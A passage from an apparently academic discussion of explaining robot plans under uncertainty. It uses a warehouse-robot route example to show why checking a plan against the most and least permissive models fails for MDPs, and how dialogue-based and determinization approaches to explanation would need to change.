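In an invented example, a warehouse robot loses its package whenever it slips. The robot's route crosses two slippery cells, and the delivery earns 10. Another route crosses one slippery cell to a chute where the delivery earns 9. The robot knows only that the employee puts the probability of a slip on each slippery cell between 0 and 0.5. In the most permissive model, the robot never slips, and its route is better by 10 to 9. In the least permissive model, its route can still succeed, so the plan passes both checks. But if the employee puts the slip probability at 0.5, the robot's route is worth $10 \times 0.5^2 =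 2.5$ and the other is worth $9 \times 0.5 = 4.5$, so she would prefer the other route.

The test fails because the value of a policy depends on the model, whereas in the deterministic setting a plan that works has the same cost in every model. A robot could also check optimality in the least permissive model, which is enough here. But with many uncertain probabilities and rewards, it may be hard to tell which combination is worst for its policy.

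Dung and Son's dialogue would also need changes to work for MDPs. A worse policy in an MDP usually has a lower value, which may depend on many parameters, rather than failing at a step whose precondition isn't met. If the robot asked Asha and Ben for a better plan than its shortcut, both would suggest the long way round, and the robot couldn't tell which of them was wrong about the slip probability and which about the penalty.

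Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati suggest that a deterministic version of a task with chance events may be enough for many explanations. This would probably work for the detour to the inspection station, since the employee's confusion there has nothing to do with slipping. It wouldn't work for the shortcut, where she and the robot disagree about a probability and a penalty.
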